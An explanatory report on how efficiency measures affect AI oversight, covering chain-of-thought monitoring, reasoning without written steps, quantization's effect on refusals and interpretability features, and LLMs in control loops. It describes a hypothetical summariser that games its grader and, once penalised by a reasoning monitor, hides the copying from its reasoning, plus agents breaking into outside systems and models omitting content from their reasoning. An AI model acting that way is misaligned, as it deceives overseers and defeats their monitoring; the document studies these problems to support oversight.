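On harmful requests, L1's published score of 0.81 implies that its text was about 19% shorter, while the preference-trained version's 0.92 implies only about 6%. The preference-trained version lost 3.8 percentage points of safety and L1 lost 10, so both lost about the same amount of safety for each token saved. The better evidence for preference training comes from two other models, where safe handling of harmful requests rose from 71.5% to 82.2% and from 30.5% to 34.8%.

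Thinkless, a method that trains a model to adjust how much it reasons, made a model with 1.5 billion weights worse on all three tests. By the same calculation, the trained model also seems to have written about 40% more than the original on harmful requests and unanswerable questions.

### When training removes the evidence

Operators have good reasons to control what a model writes in its reasoning. A hospital, for example, may not want it to speculate about a patient's honesty. The obvious method is to penalise such text in training, but this can leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

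Suppose the hospital summariser has learned to copy last year's summary instead of reading the new notes, because the training grader scores the polished old text slightly higher. The developer adds a monitor that checks the reasoning and subtracts, say, 0.5 from the score whenever the reasoning mentions copying.

| Behaviour | Grader's score | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the new notes | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
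| Copies and mentions it in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copies without mentioning it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Training favours the last row, so the copying continues and the monitor finds nothing. Without the penalty, copying earns the same reward whether or not the model mentions it, so the model has no incentive to stop mentioning it. The developer could then notice the problem and correct the grader. A penalty can still work if the model can't carry out the behaviour without writing about it, but a developer would have trouble telling whether the behaviour had stopped or was just hidden, since the reasoning looks clean either way.

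The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. The Forum is an industry group of AI developers. A hospital that only needs to keep some reasoning off the doctor's screen can filter it after the monitor has read it, which doesn't train the model to change its reasoning.

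Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning.

If an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is one bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict which it will be with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provided 0.53 bits of information. The method needs no labelled examples and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a monitor.

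Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable: one through shortening, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe replies from models whose reasoning had not become less monitorable. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing what caused it. In the diagnosis task, an argument for anxiety predicts a diagnosis of anxiety very well but doesn't show the influence of the patient's sex.

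### Models that need less text

All of this assumes that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on interviews with 25 experts.

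One of AISI's measures is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any steps, expressed as the estimated time a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested before reached at most about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of 37 tests to estimate how long people take on tasks that Astra gets right 50% of the time without written reasoning. The answer was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, and there were too few long tasks to find Astra's limit. The paper therefore added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would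 fail them all. Without those, the estimate on the 31 short-answer tests was 2.5 hours.

The raw scores are firmer evidence of a large change. Without written steps, Astra's accuracy was 77% on competition maths, up from 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on a set of hard pattern puzzles, up from 1%. But a 50% success rate is too low for work where reliability is critical. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length without written steps falls to about 1.5 minutes, so a careful operator would still want written reasoning for most difficult work.

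The same tests show that extra tokens can help even when they are irrelevant. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's competition maths score by about 12 percentage points. The added positions let the model do more computation, but a monitor reading them can see only the numbers.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, investigated where the ability to reason without writing comes from. This ability improved as the perplexity of the base model (one trained only to predict text) fell, and some changes in architecture also improved it. Developers work to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable, so they can't easily avoid this loss of transparency by giving up an optional feature.

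Wang and colleagues also measured how well models can control their reasoning text on request, an ability that makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this ability. In March 2026, OpenAI had found it reassuring that models were poor at this, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Neither measure is the same as monitorability, and a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its steps. Wang and colleagues nonetheless expect the reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

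### Reasoning in activations

Some designs move the reasoning out of the text on purpose. A looped language model passes each token through the same layers several times before it writes the next one. If Llama 3 8B could loop four times, each token would pass through 128 layers with no extra weights to store. Each token would take four times the computation, but the whole response could take less if the model could then skip its written reasoning. A 200-token answer would take about 13 trillion operations, while an ordinary model would need 67 trillion to write the same answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The wait would fall from 34 seconds to about six.

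That is the best case, and current looped models that reason well still write out some of their reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the effect of looping on monitorability as largely unexplored. It found only one open family, Ouro, that reasons well and also lets researchers vary the number of loops.

A more radical design feeds the model's final activations back in as its next input, without turning them into a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 passes on at most 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. The model can therefore carry much more information from one step to the next, but a monitor has no words to read and must rely on probes or similar tools.

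Customers can't tell from a model's answers how much of its reasoning happens without readable text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that outside evaluators verify reports on opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can perform without writing anything readable. The reports would cover companies' internal prototypes as well as released models.

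### What customers can see

OpenAI has withheld the raw reasoning of its commercial models since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Customers could request a summary or receive only a count of the reasoning tokens they had paid for. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then switched to summaries for most customers with Claude 4 a few months later. People who run an open model themselves, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-20b, can read all the text it writes.

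A summary of the reasoning is much weaker evidence than the full text, because a separate model usually writes it and may leave out a line that would have worried a doctor. The hospital that rents a commercial model therefore pays for reasoning it can't fully inspect. The developer of the technician's tablet can inspect all of the reasoning, but small models benefit less from it, and the tablet has little memory or time to run it.

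### How far to rely on it

Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, called monitoring of reasoning a core part of the company's safety strategy that "has no good substitute now". In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal argument for keeping reasoning readable. They point to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it. They say that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. An investigator who can see only an AI's actions would often struggle to tell whether it acted by mistake or on purpose.

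The argument against relying on reasoning text is that its value depends on properties that developers don't fully control and that are getting worse. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, including reasoning text. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed with Ansari on five, but rated reasoning text one step less ready than Ansari had. AISI still considers monitoring reasoning text useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in these properties will reverse by itself.

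Preserving readable reasoning seems worth a moderate loss of efficiency, since the text can reveal a problem that nothing else would. Finding no sign of a problem in the text is much weaker evidence that there isn't one, particularly on tasks the model could have done without writing out its reasoning. Summarising a patient's record is probably such a task for the strongest models. A link from each sentence of the summary to its source note is a better safeguard there, because the doctor can check the note without trusting the model's account of its reasoning.

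## What happens to control and interpretability when a model is compressed for small hardware?

A turbine technician works offline, so the tablet has to hold the model, its cache and every safeguard. Developers make room by compressing the model. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning removes some weights. Developers usually check the compressed model by measuring how well it predicts text or answers questions. These tests can miss changes in what the model refuses to do and in what its activations represent.

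### Memory and speed

Llama 3 8B's eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version would leave up to 12 gigabytes of a 16-gigabyte tablet for everything else.

Compression also speeds up writing, because the chip has less to fetch for each token. For a single user, the limit is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of weights + size of cache).

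Suppose the device moves 100 gigabytes a second. With an almost empty cache, it could generate at most 25 tokens a second at 4 bits, compared with 6 at 16 bits if it had room for those weights. A 200-token answer would take 8 seconds instead of 32. The gain shrinks as pages of the manual fill the cache. At 32,000 tokens, the cache takes up 4.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the compressed weights, and the 4-bit limit falls to 12 tokens a second.

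How fast the model reads the prompt depends on arithmetic speed, so smaller weights help much less at this stage. If the tablet performs five trillion operations a second, it needs about 13 seconds to read 4,000 tokens of the manual. Storing the weights in 4 bits doesn't shorten that time unless the chip can also do the arithmetic at lower precision.

Yuan and colleagues found that 4-bit storage cut memory and energy use by a factor of up to 3.9 and lowered average task scores by 3–5%. For one model with 14 billion weights, the score fell from 0.472 to 0.436, a drop of 3.6 percentage points, or 7.6% of the original score.

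A developer who rejects this loss still needs a model that fits on the tablet. A model with two billion weights at 16 bits takes up the same 4 gigabytes as one with eight billion weights at 4 bits. Most research compares a compressed model with its uncompressed original, which the tablet couldn't run, so it doesn't show which of the two 4-gigabyte models would be safer.

### How compression changes the weights

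The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. For b bits, the spacing is

step = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1).

The software divides each weight by the step, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored number by the step. For four weights whose largest is 0.70, the step at 4 bits is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

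| Original weight | Divided by the step | Stored number | Weight at 4 bits | Weight at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.331 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 |

One large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the other weights in its group. If the first weight were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero.

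An error also matters more when the weight multiplies a large input. Suppose the last weight's input is usually about 10 and the others' inputs are about 1. Rounding 0.04 to zero then changes the output by 0.4, more than all the other errors together. AWQ, a common quantization method, uses sample text to find weights with large inputs. It scales these weights up before rounding and compensates for the scaling afterwards. If it multiplies 0.04 by 4, the resulting 0.16 rounds to 0.20. Dividing by 4 then gives 0.05, so the output error falls from 0.4 to 0.1. GPTQ, another common method, also uses sample text, but it rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the errors so far.

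Pruning methods differ in a similar way. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it would remove the 0.04 weight first. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input. This gives 0.4 for the 0.04 weight and 0.12 for the third weight, so Wanda would remove the third. SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps.

Pruning reduces a model's memory use by a smaller percentage than the share of weights removed, because the file has to record which weights remain. If a developer removes half of a model's 16-bit weights and uses one bit per position to record which ones remain, the file needs nine bits per original weight. Llama 3 8B would then take up 9 gigabytes, more than twice its size at 4 bits per weight.

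### When quality holds but refusals fall

A model on an offline tablet has no larger model to check it, so its trained refusals matter more. It might need to refuse a technician who asks how to disable the trip that stops a turbine from overspeeding. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether good quality scores are enough to show that such refusals have survived compression.

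The tests covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while the quality score, which measured how closely replies resembled reference texts, improved or fell by less than two points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ.

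The other compressed versions used GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The number in a GGUF format's name is its approximate bits per weight. The last column of the table uses an AI judge's labels, while the range of 12 to 68 points comes from a separate measure of refusals.

| Format | Approximate bits | Versions tested | Quality held, refusals fell | Largest change in refusals (points) |
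|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The worst case was the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. Its quality score rose by 8.5 points and its refusals fell by 68, so a developer who looked only at quality would have preferred it to the original. Mistral 7B lost 12 points under GPTQ and 16 under AWQ. Both versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

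The number of bits can't explain these results, since Q4_K_M uses about as many as AWQ and GPTQ. One possible reason is that AWQ and GPTQ fit their rounding to sample text. If the sample contains few harmful requests, they may preserve the weights that matter for ordinary text and add more error to those that produce refusals. Differences between test runs could also account for part of the gap, because Kadadekar combined earlier GGUF results with newer ones for AWQ and GPTQ. This is worth checking because a quality score rose by eight points after compression, which is surprising.

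A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. None of the dangerous versions changed category, though no humans checked the labels. Each request was a single message, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

### Why the refusal direction is a poor check

Compression can remove most of a model's refusals while barely changing its internal refusal direction, so checking that direction may not reveal the loss. Researchers can estimate the direction from harmful and harmless requests, much as they would a steering vector. Kadadekar compared it before and after compression using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

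These results are compatible because cosine similarity doesn't measure strength. Suppose a model refuses when activation along the refusal direction exceeds 3, and a harmful request produces an activation of 5. If compression reduces that activation to 2.5, the direction is the same but the model complies. Later layers could also respond differently to an unchanged signal. Kadadekar didn't test either explanation. Three other internal checks also didn't distinguish the dangerous versions from the safe ones. Neurons linked to safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in both safe and dangerous versions.

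The wording of the refusals was more informative. Versions that refused less often after compression tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. A score based on four such features flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low-risk. Kadadekar chose the features and cut-offs using the same data, so the score needs recalibration before use elsewhere.

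### Evidence that refusals can survive

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, found much smaller changes in behaviour. They tested five Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 9B at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using a rounding method that needs no sample text. From 16 to 4 bits, the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests rose from 95.8% to 96.2% for Gemma and from 75.4% to 78.9% for Qwen3-8B. None of the six models gave harmful replies more often at 4 bits than at 16.

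They also used Anthropic's Jacobian lens to examine each model's activations just before it began to reply, counting words about danger or refusal among those the model was most ready to write. They calculated how often a random harmful request produced more of these words than a harmless request that sounded alarming. For Qwen3-1.7B, this rate fell from 90% to 85% when the model was compressed to 4 bits. For the larger ordinary models, it changed by less than one percentage point.

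Words linked to compliance shifted more, becoming four to five percentage points more likely to favour the harmful request in the three ordinary Qwen3 models. Prosvirnin and colleagues call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models, but harmful replies did not increase in their own behavioural tests. Polite refusals contain some of the same words, so the shift could partly reflect a change in how the models refuse.

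One of the six models was a version of Qwen3-4B edited to remove its refusals. When it was compressed to 4 bits, its score for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests rose from 59% to 68%, probably because rounding erased part of the edit. Compression can evidently undo a precise change to the weights whether the change made the model safer or more dangerous.

The two papers used different models and quantization methods, so their results don't really contradict each other. Together they suggest that a developer can often quantize a model to 4 bits without losing its refusals, but has to test the refusals directly to find out.

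### What happens to a model's features

A developer may also want to reuse the probes and feature dictionaries built for the original model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether the features found by sparse autoencoders keep their meaning when a model's weights are rounded to the nearest value the compressed format allows. Duan ran the same text through the original and compressed models, encoded both sets of activations with the same frozen autoencoder, and calculated the correlation between each feature's values in the two models.

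A correlation of 1 means that a feature rises and falls in the same pattern on the same tokens. Duan included only features active on more than one token in 1,000, and classed those with correlations above 0.9 as surviving, those from 0.5 to 0.9 as degraded and those below 0.5 as damaged. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
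| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original in five separate samples, even though 18.7% of its features had degraded. When Duan gave the model more context, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, where nearly half the features had degraded.

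The original model's perplexity was 459 in the main test, which cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 with more context. Both are high for a modern model, so a small improvement on them is weak evidence that the compressed model is as useful. The share of features counted as surviving also depends on the threshold. For Pythia-70M, the other model tested, 80% of features survived at 6 bits with a threshold of 0.8, but 44% with a threshold of 0.95.

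Correlation can also miss a change that affects a monitor. If every reading of a feature halved, the correlation with the original readings would still be 1, but a monitor with a fixed alarm level could miss cases it used to flag.

The damage was predictable, because features with a high peak activation in the original model usually survived. On Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. A developer could use peak activation to choose features for a monitor before compressing the model. Duan tested simple rounding on two small models, so the percentages may not apply to AWQ, GPTQ or a model with eight billion weights.

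### Whether an old dictionary still works

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reported a more encouraging result earlier, in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and autoencoders trained on the original models still worked on the pruned ones with only a slight loss. In one layer of Gemma, the old autoencoder accounted for 86.7% of the variation in the activations, compared with 88.3% for a new one trained on the pruned model, so retraining would gain little by this measure.

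The 2025 paper tested pruning and mostly measured how well the old dictionary describes the compressed model's activations. Duan tested rounding and measured whether each feature still responds to the same text. Suppose the original hospital summariser had a feature for allergies, and compression stops the model from detecting an allergy in one note. The dictionary could describe the new activations perfectly and correctly show the allergy feature as inactive. The reconstruction score would stay high while the feature's correlation with the original fell. Duan's measure doesn't distinguish between a dictionary that misreads the model and one that correctly shows the model has changed.

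Reconstruction scores also average over all features, which can hide failures in a few. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) checked whether people could still use individual features to change what a pruned model represents. In one test, they switched off features that linked gender to profession and measured how much of the link disappeared. In another, they checked whether switching off one concept's features affected that concept without disturbing others. The table shows average scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B with half the weights pruned, where higher is better.

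| Pruning method | Preserves the model's predictions | Removes an unwanted link | Affects only the intended concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the first score by less than 3% but lowered the other two by 57% and 79%. Even Wanda, which left the first score unchanged, weakened the edits by 21% and 28%. These results help reconcile the earlier papers by showing that a dictionary can describe a compressed model well overall and still be less useful for changing a particular behaviour.

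Gupte and colleagues explain the ranking by how far each method moves the activations. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW and the layer's input is x, the expected disturbance is

ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖².

Magnitude pruning ignores a layer's inputs x, while Wanda and SparseGPT take them into account. In theory, SparseGPT should perform best because it approximates ε² most closely, but Wanda did better than SparseGPT on most of the feature tests. The theory therefore explains why magnitude pruning does badly, but it can't be used to choose between Wanda and SparseGPT.

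Middle layers degraded most, possibly because errors from earlier layers carry into them. When Gupte and colleagues used Wanda to prune early layers less and later ones more, perplexity fell from 212 to 148. Both figures are high enough that the pruned model would probably write poor text, so the result is only weak evidence about where to prune.

### Whether small models predict large ones

Developers often try a compression method on a small model first because it takes less compute. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that the results apply to larger models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Parts of the attention step called retrieval heads find the right name and raise its score. If compression weakens them, other parts of the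 model can partly compensate.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much of their contribution the damaged heads lost and how far the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the damage that reaches the output. When they reduced the heads' weights to 4 bits, this share was 0.55 in a model with 410 million weights and 0.91 in one with 12 billion, with some variation in between. Much of the small model's apparent tolerance therefore came from compensation, which was weaker in the large model.

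The title of Gupta and colleagues' paper suggests that compression hurts large models more, but the total harm also depends on how much damage compression does initially. If 4-bit rounding cost a small model's heads 1.0 points of score and a large model's heads 0.4, the output would lose 0.55 in the small model and 0.36 in the large one. In two of the middle-sized models, 4-bit rounding did too little damage to reach the level that Gupta and colleagues wanted to compare. Kadadekar also saw the largest loss of refusals in the smallest Llama model. Gupta and colleagues tested one type of sentence and simulated the rounding, so their experiments are better evidence about compensation than about which size of model to compress.

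Compensation also makes interpretation harder. A compressed model can compute the right answer differently from the original, so a circuit that researchers traced in the original may no longer explain the answer. This could matter for the technician's assistant, which has to copy the right torque value from the manual. That task resembles finding the right name in a sentence, though nobody has shown that the two tasks use the same attention heads.

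### Compressing the cache

When the prompt is long, the key-value cache takes up substantial memory in addition to the weights. Storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce it from 4.2 gigabytes to about 1 gigabyte at 32,000 tokens. Another way to shrink it is to delete the keys and values of tokens that have received little attention so far.

Deletion can make a model ignore an instruction. Suppose the prompt begins with a rule to write "null" when the manual gives no torque value. The rule may receive little attention while the model reads thirty pages of the manual, so the software deletes it. When the model reaches the torque field, it can no longer attend to the rule. Some of the rule's content may survive in the activations of later tokens, so the model might still follow it part of the time. If the prompt contains ten rules and the model loses only this one, a test that averages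 over all ten would still show about 90% compliance.

Rounding the cache introduces small errors in the stored keys. These errors can noticeably change which text the model draws on, because attention weights depend on the exponential of each key's score. Suppose the model attends to only two rows of a torque table, with scores of 5.0 and 4.5. The first row gets 62% of the attention and the second gets 38%. If a rounding error raises the second score by 0.5, each row gets half, and the model is more likely to copy the wrong value.

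The operator can exempt instructions from both kinds of compression, since a page of rules takes up little memory even at full precision. A requirement is even safer if a grammar or steering vector enforces it, because grammars and steering vectors aren't stored in the cache. The torque table is harder to protect because the operator can't know in advance which row the technician will need.

### Language models in control loops

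A late output can be as harmful as a wrong one when a model helps run a machine. At 25 tokens a second, even a one-token command takes 40 milliseconds. A controller that adjusts a motor 1,000 times a second would make 40 corrections in that time.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend that the language model act as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, it chooses a target or an operating mode, and a conventional controller with proven stability does the fast work. Engineers can then treat the model's faults much like familiar network faults. When the model generates slowly, the controller receives a decision based on old measurements. If the model fails to answer in time, the controller keeps the last setting. An invented value acts as a disturbance that the controller has to withstand.

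For many controllers, engineers can limit the effect of a wrong setting:

change in command ≤ L × error in setting,

where L is the most that the command can change per unit of the setting. If a heater's power changes by at most 50 watts per degree, a target that is wrong by 4 degrees changes the power by at most 200 watts. The limit is useful only if the error has a limit too, and a language model could write 700 degrees instead of 70. A range check or a grammar can rule that out. Du and Chan add a safety filter, which changes each command by the smallest amount needed to keep the machine within safe conditions. The filter needs an accurate model of the machine to do this.

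This arrangement keeps the strongest guarantees in the part of the system that engineers understand best. It doesn't prove that the whole system is stable, because nobody can guarantee a limit on how often or how badly a language model will err. Du and Chan call their stability argument a design template rather than a theorem, and describe the lack of formal proofs as the field's central open problem.

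Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) gave language models more direct control, in a setting slow enough to allow it. Five models regulated the temperature of a box about half a metre wide. Once a minute for about six hours, each model read the temperature and the target, set a heater and a fan, and explained its choice. The smaller models, with one to seven billion weights, often misunderstood what the heater and fan would do. Qwen3 14B and GPT-4o followed the target accurately, and their control became smoother and used less energy when they could first test a plan in a physics simulation.

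Compression could determine whether such a model runs locally at all. Its 14 billion weights take up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 7 at 4 bits. With the 4-bit version, a device that moves 100 gigabytes a second could generate about 850 tokens a minute. Østensen and colleagues compared models of different sizes rather than different levels of compression, so a developer would have to check that the 4-bit version still handles the heater correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' explanations may not be faithful.

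### Dividing work between device and cloud

When a connection is available, the device can work like a cascade, answering routine questions itself and sending harder ones to a larger model in a data centre. If the device takes 8 seconds per answer and sends 10% of questions on to the larger model, which takes another 5 seconds, the average wait is 8.5 seconds. The wait is shorter if the device can recognise a hard question before it writes an answer.

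The weak point is deciding what to send. A small model that is confidently wrong about a torque value won't send the question. If a probe makes the decision, compression can shift its readings, so the device may send too few questions if it uses a threshold chosen on the original model. The device also needs a rule for when the connection fails. In a control loop, it can keep the last safe setting for a limited time. The technician's assistant should say that it can't confirm the value and give the page number, because an old answer about a different bolt would be dangerous.

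A split is not always possible. A hospital may not allow patient records to leave its building, and a turbine in a remote location may have no signal. In such cases, the device has to run all the safeguards itself.

### Which safeguards fit on the device

The estimates below are for Llama 3 8B quantized to 4 bits and running on the tablet described earlier. The model's weights take up 4 gigabytes, and each token takes 40 milliseconds.

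| Safeguard | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Little | About 0.1 milliseconds per token on a server, probably more on a tablet |
| Probe on one layer | 8 kilobytes | Almost none |
| Sparse autoencoder on one layer, 128,000 features | 1 gigabyte | 10 milliseconds per token |
| Guard classifier with one billion weights at 4 bits | 0.5 gigabytes, plus its cache | About 2 seconds to read 4,200 tokens |
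| 4,000 tokens of written reasoning | 0.5 gigabytes of cache | At least 160 seconds |

A grammar and a probe fit easily. A small guard classifier also fits if the technician can accept two more seconds per answer. The autoencoder would slow text generation by a quarter if it processed every token. Writing out extended reasoning would take far too long for the technician standing beside a turbine.

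Compressing the main model affects each of these safeguards differently. A grammar still guarantees the form of a completed record, because the software that enforces it doesn't depend on the model's weights. The guard classifier has its own weights, but a developer who compresses those too has to retest it. A probe reads the main model's activations, which compression changes, so the probe's weights and threshold may no longer suit them. The developer can retrain the probe without new labelled examples by running the existing ones through the compressed model with the tablet's software and cache settings. Retraining an autoencoder takes far more computation, and its features then need new labels.

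## Can one method improve all three at once?

Operators would face fewer trade-offs if one change made a model easier to control, easier to understand and more efficient. In *Towards Controllable and Explainable Text Generation via Causal Intervention in LLMs*, Qiu, Fang and Kang (2025) report a method that does this by overwriting a small part of a model's activations. They recommend it for uses where reliability is critical and for devices with limited resources.

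### How the method works

The method starts from a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from its causes. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives the standard form,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(causes of Xᵢ, noise),

and defines an intervention as replacing at least one of these rules. For example, a thermostat turns a heater on when the room is cold. Someone who only watches will see that the heater runs in cold rooms and might conclude that it cools them. Switching the heater on by hand replaces the thermostat's rule and shows what the heater really does.

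Qiu and colleagues use three variables: the input X determines the activations H, which determine the output Y. To control an attribute such as formality, they replace part of H:

H′ = H(1 − M) + φ(c)M.

The mask M has a 1 for each number to replace and a 0 for each number to keep. φ(c) is a learned list of replacement values for a setting c such as "formal". The multiplication works entry by entry, as in this invented example.

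| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations H | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Mask M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replacement values φ(formal) | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Result H′ | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

A steering vector would have added to the 1.2, whereas the mask discards it. Real masks cover at most 10% of a layer's entries for each attribute, which would be 409 of the 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. Qiu and colleagues first pick the entries that respond most to the attribute in a small labelled dataset, and training then adjusts the choice.

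The mask confines an attribute's effect to the chosen entries, as they argue, but only at the point of the edit. The next layer combines all the entries and can spread the change to any of them. The causal model, X → H → Y, describes any transformer, so it doesn't rule this out.

The replacement values also depend only on the setting, so for a given setting they are the same for every input. They may suit formality, which is much the same in every text, but they can't supply a correct dose, because that differs from patient to patient.

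### A training goal that works against control

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

prediction error + 0.5 × contrastive term + 0.1 × causal term.

The contrastive term is supposed to make activations more alike when they share an attribute. The causal term is the total difference between the model's output probabilities under two settings. Suppose the model gives "Hello" and "Hey" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when set to formal, and 0.2 and 0.8 when set to informal. The causal term is then 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. It would be zero if the setting had no effect on these probabilities, so the printed formula rewards the model for not responding to the control.

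The other terms may outweigh this one, or the formula may be a misprint. The paper contains other slips, such as a first version of the mask equation that swaps M and 1 − M. In the example above, that version would replace every entry except the third. Only the code could show what the researchers ran. They promised to release it on publication, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest later work, *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026), also controls style through a causal intervention, but it uses LoRA instead of these masks.

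### What the tests found

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on rewriting informal sentences, generating Yelp reviews with a chosen sentiment, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared it with five earlier control methods. The strongest competing method in every row below is JAM, which dates from early 2025 and shifts activations when a reply lacks the desired attribute.

| Test | New method | JAM |
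|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the requested style | 92.3% | 85.4% |
| Reviews with the requested sentiment | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Outputs matching both style and sentiment | 89.7% | 81.2% |
| Outputs with contradictory attributes | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Outputs matching combinations absent from training | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| Requested style, in a subject area absent from training | 89.4% | 78.3% |

If these figures are right, the method is good at combining attributes, which is usually harder than controlling one. But the control tests don't compare it with plain prompting or ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Both beat steering vectors in AxBench, so they are the comparisons an operator would most want to see.

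Qiu and colleagues also recommend uses they did not test, including healthcare, legal advice and financial reporting. For the news summaries, they report hallucination rates 12–20% lower than those of competing systems. However, they cut every input to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the model would have received only the opening of a typical news article. The hospital record described earlier is 156 times as long as that limit. Even at 92.3%, about 77 outputs in 1,000 would miss the requirement, which might be acceptable if the requirement concerns tone but not if it concerns allergies.

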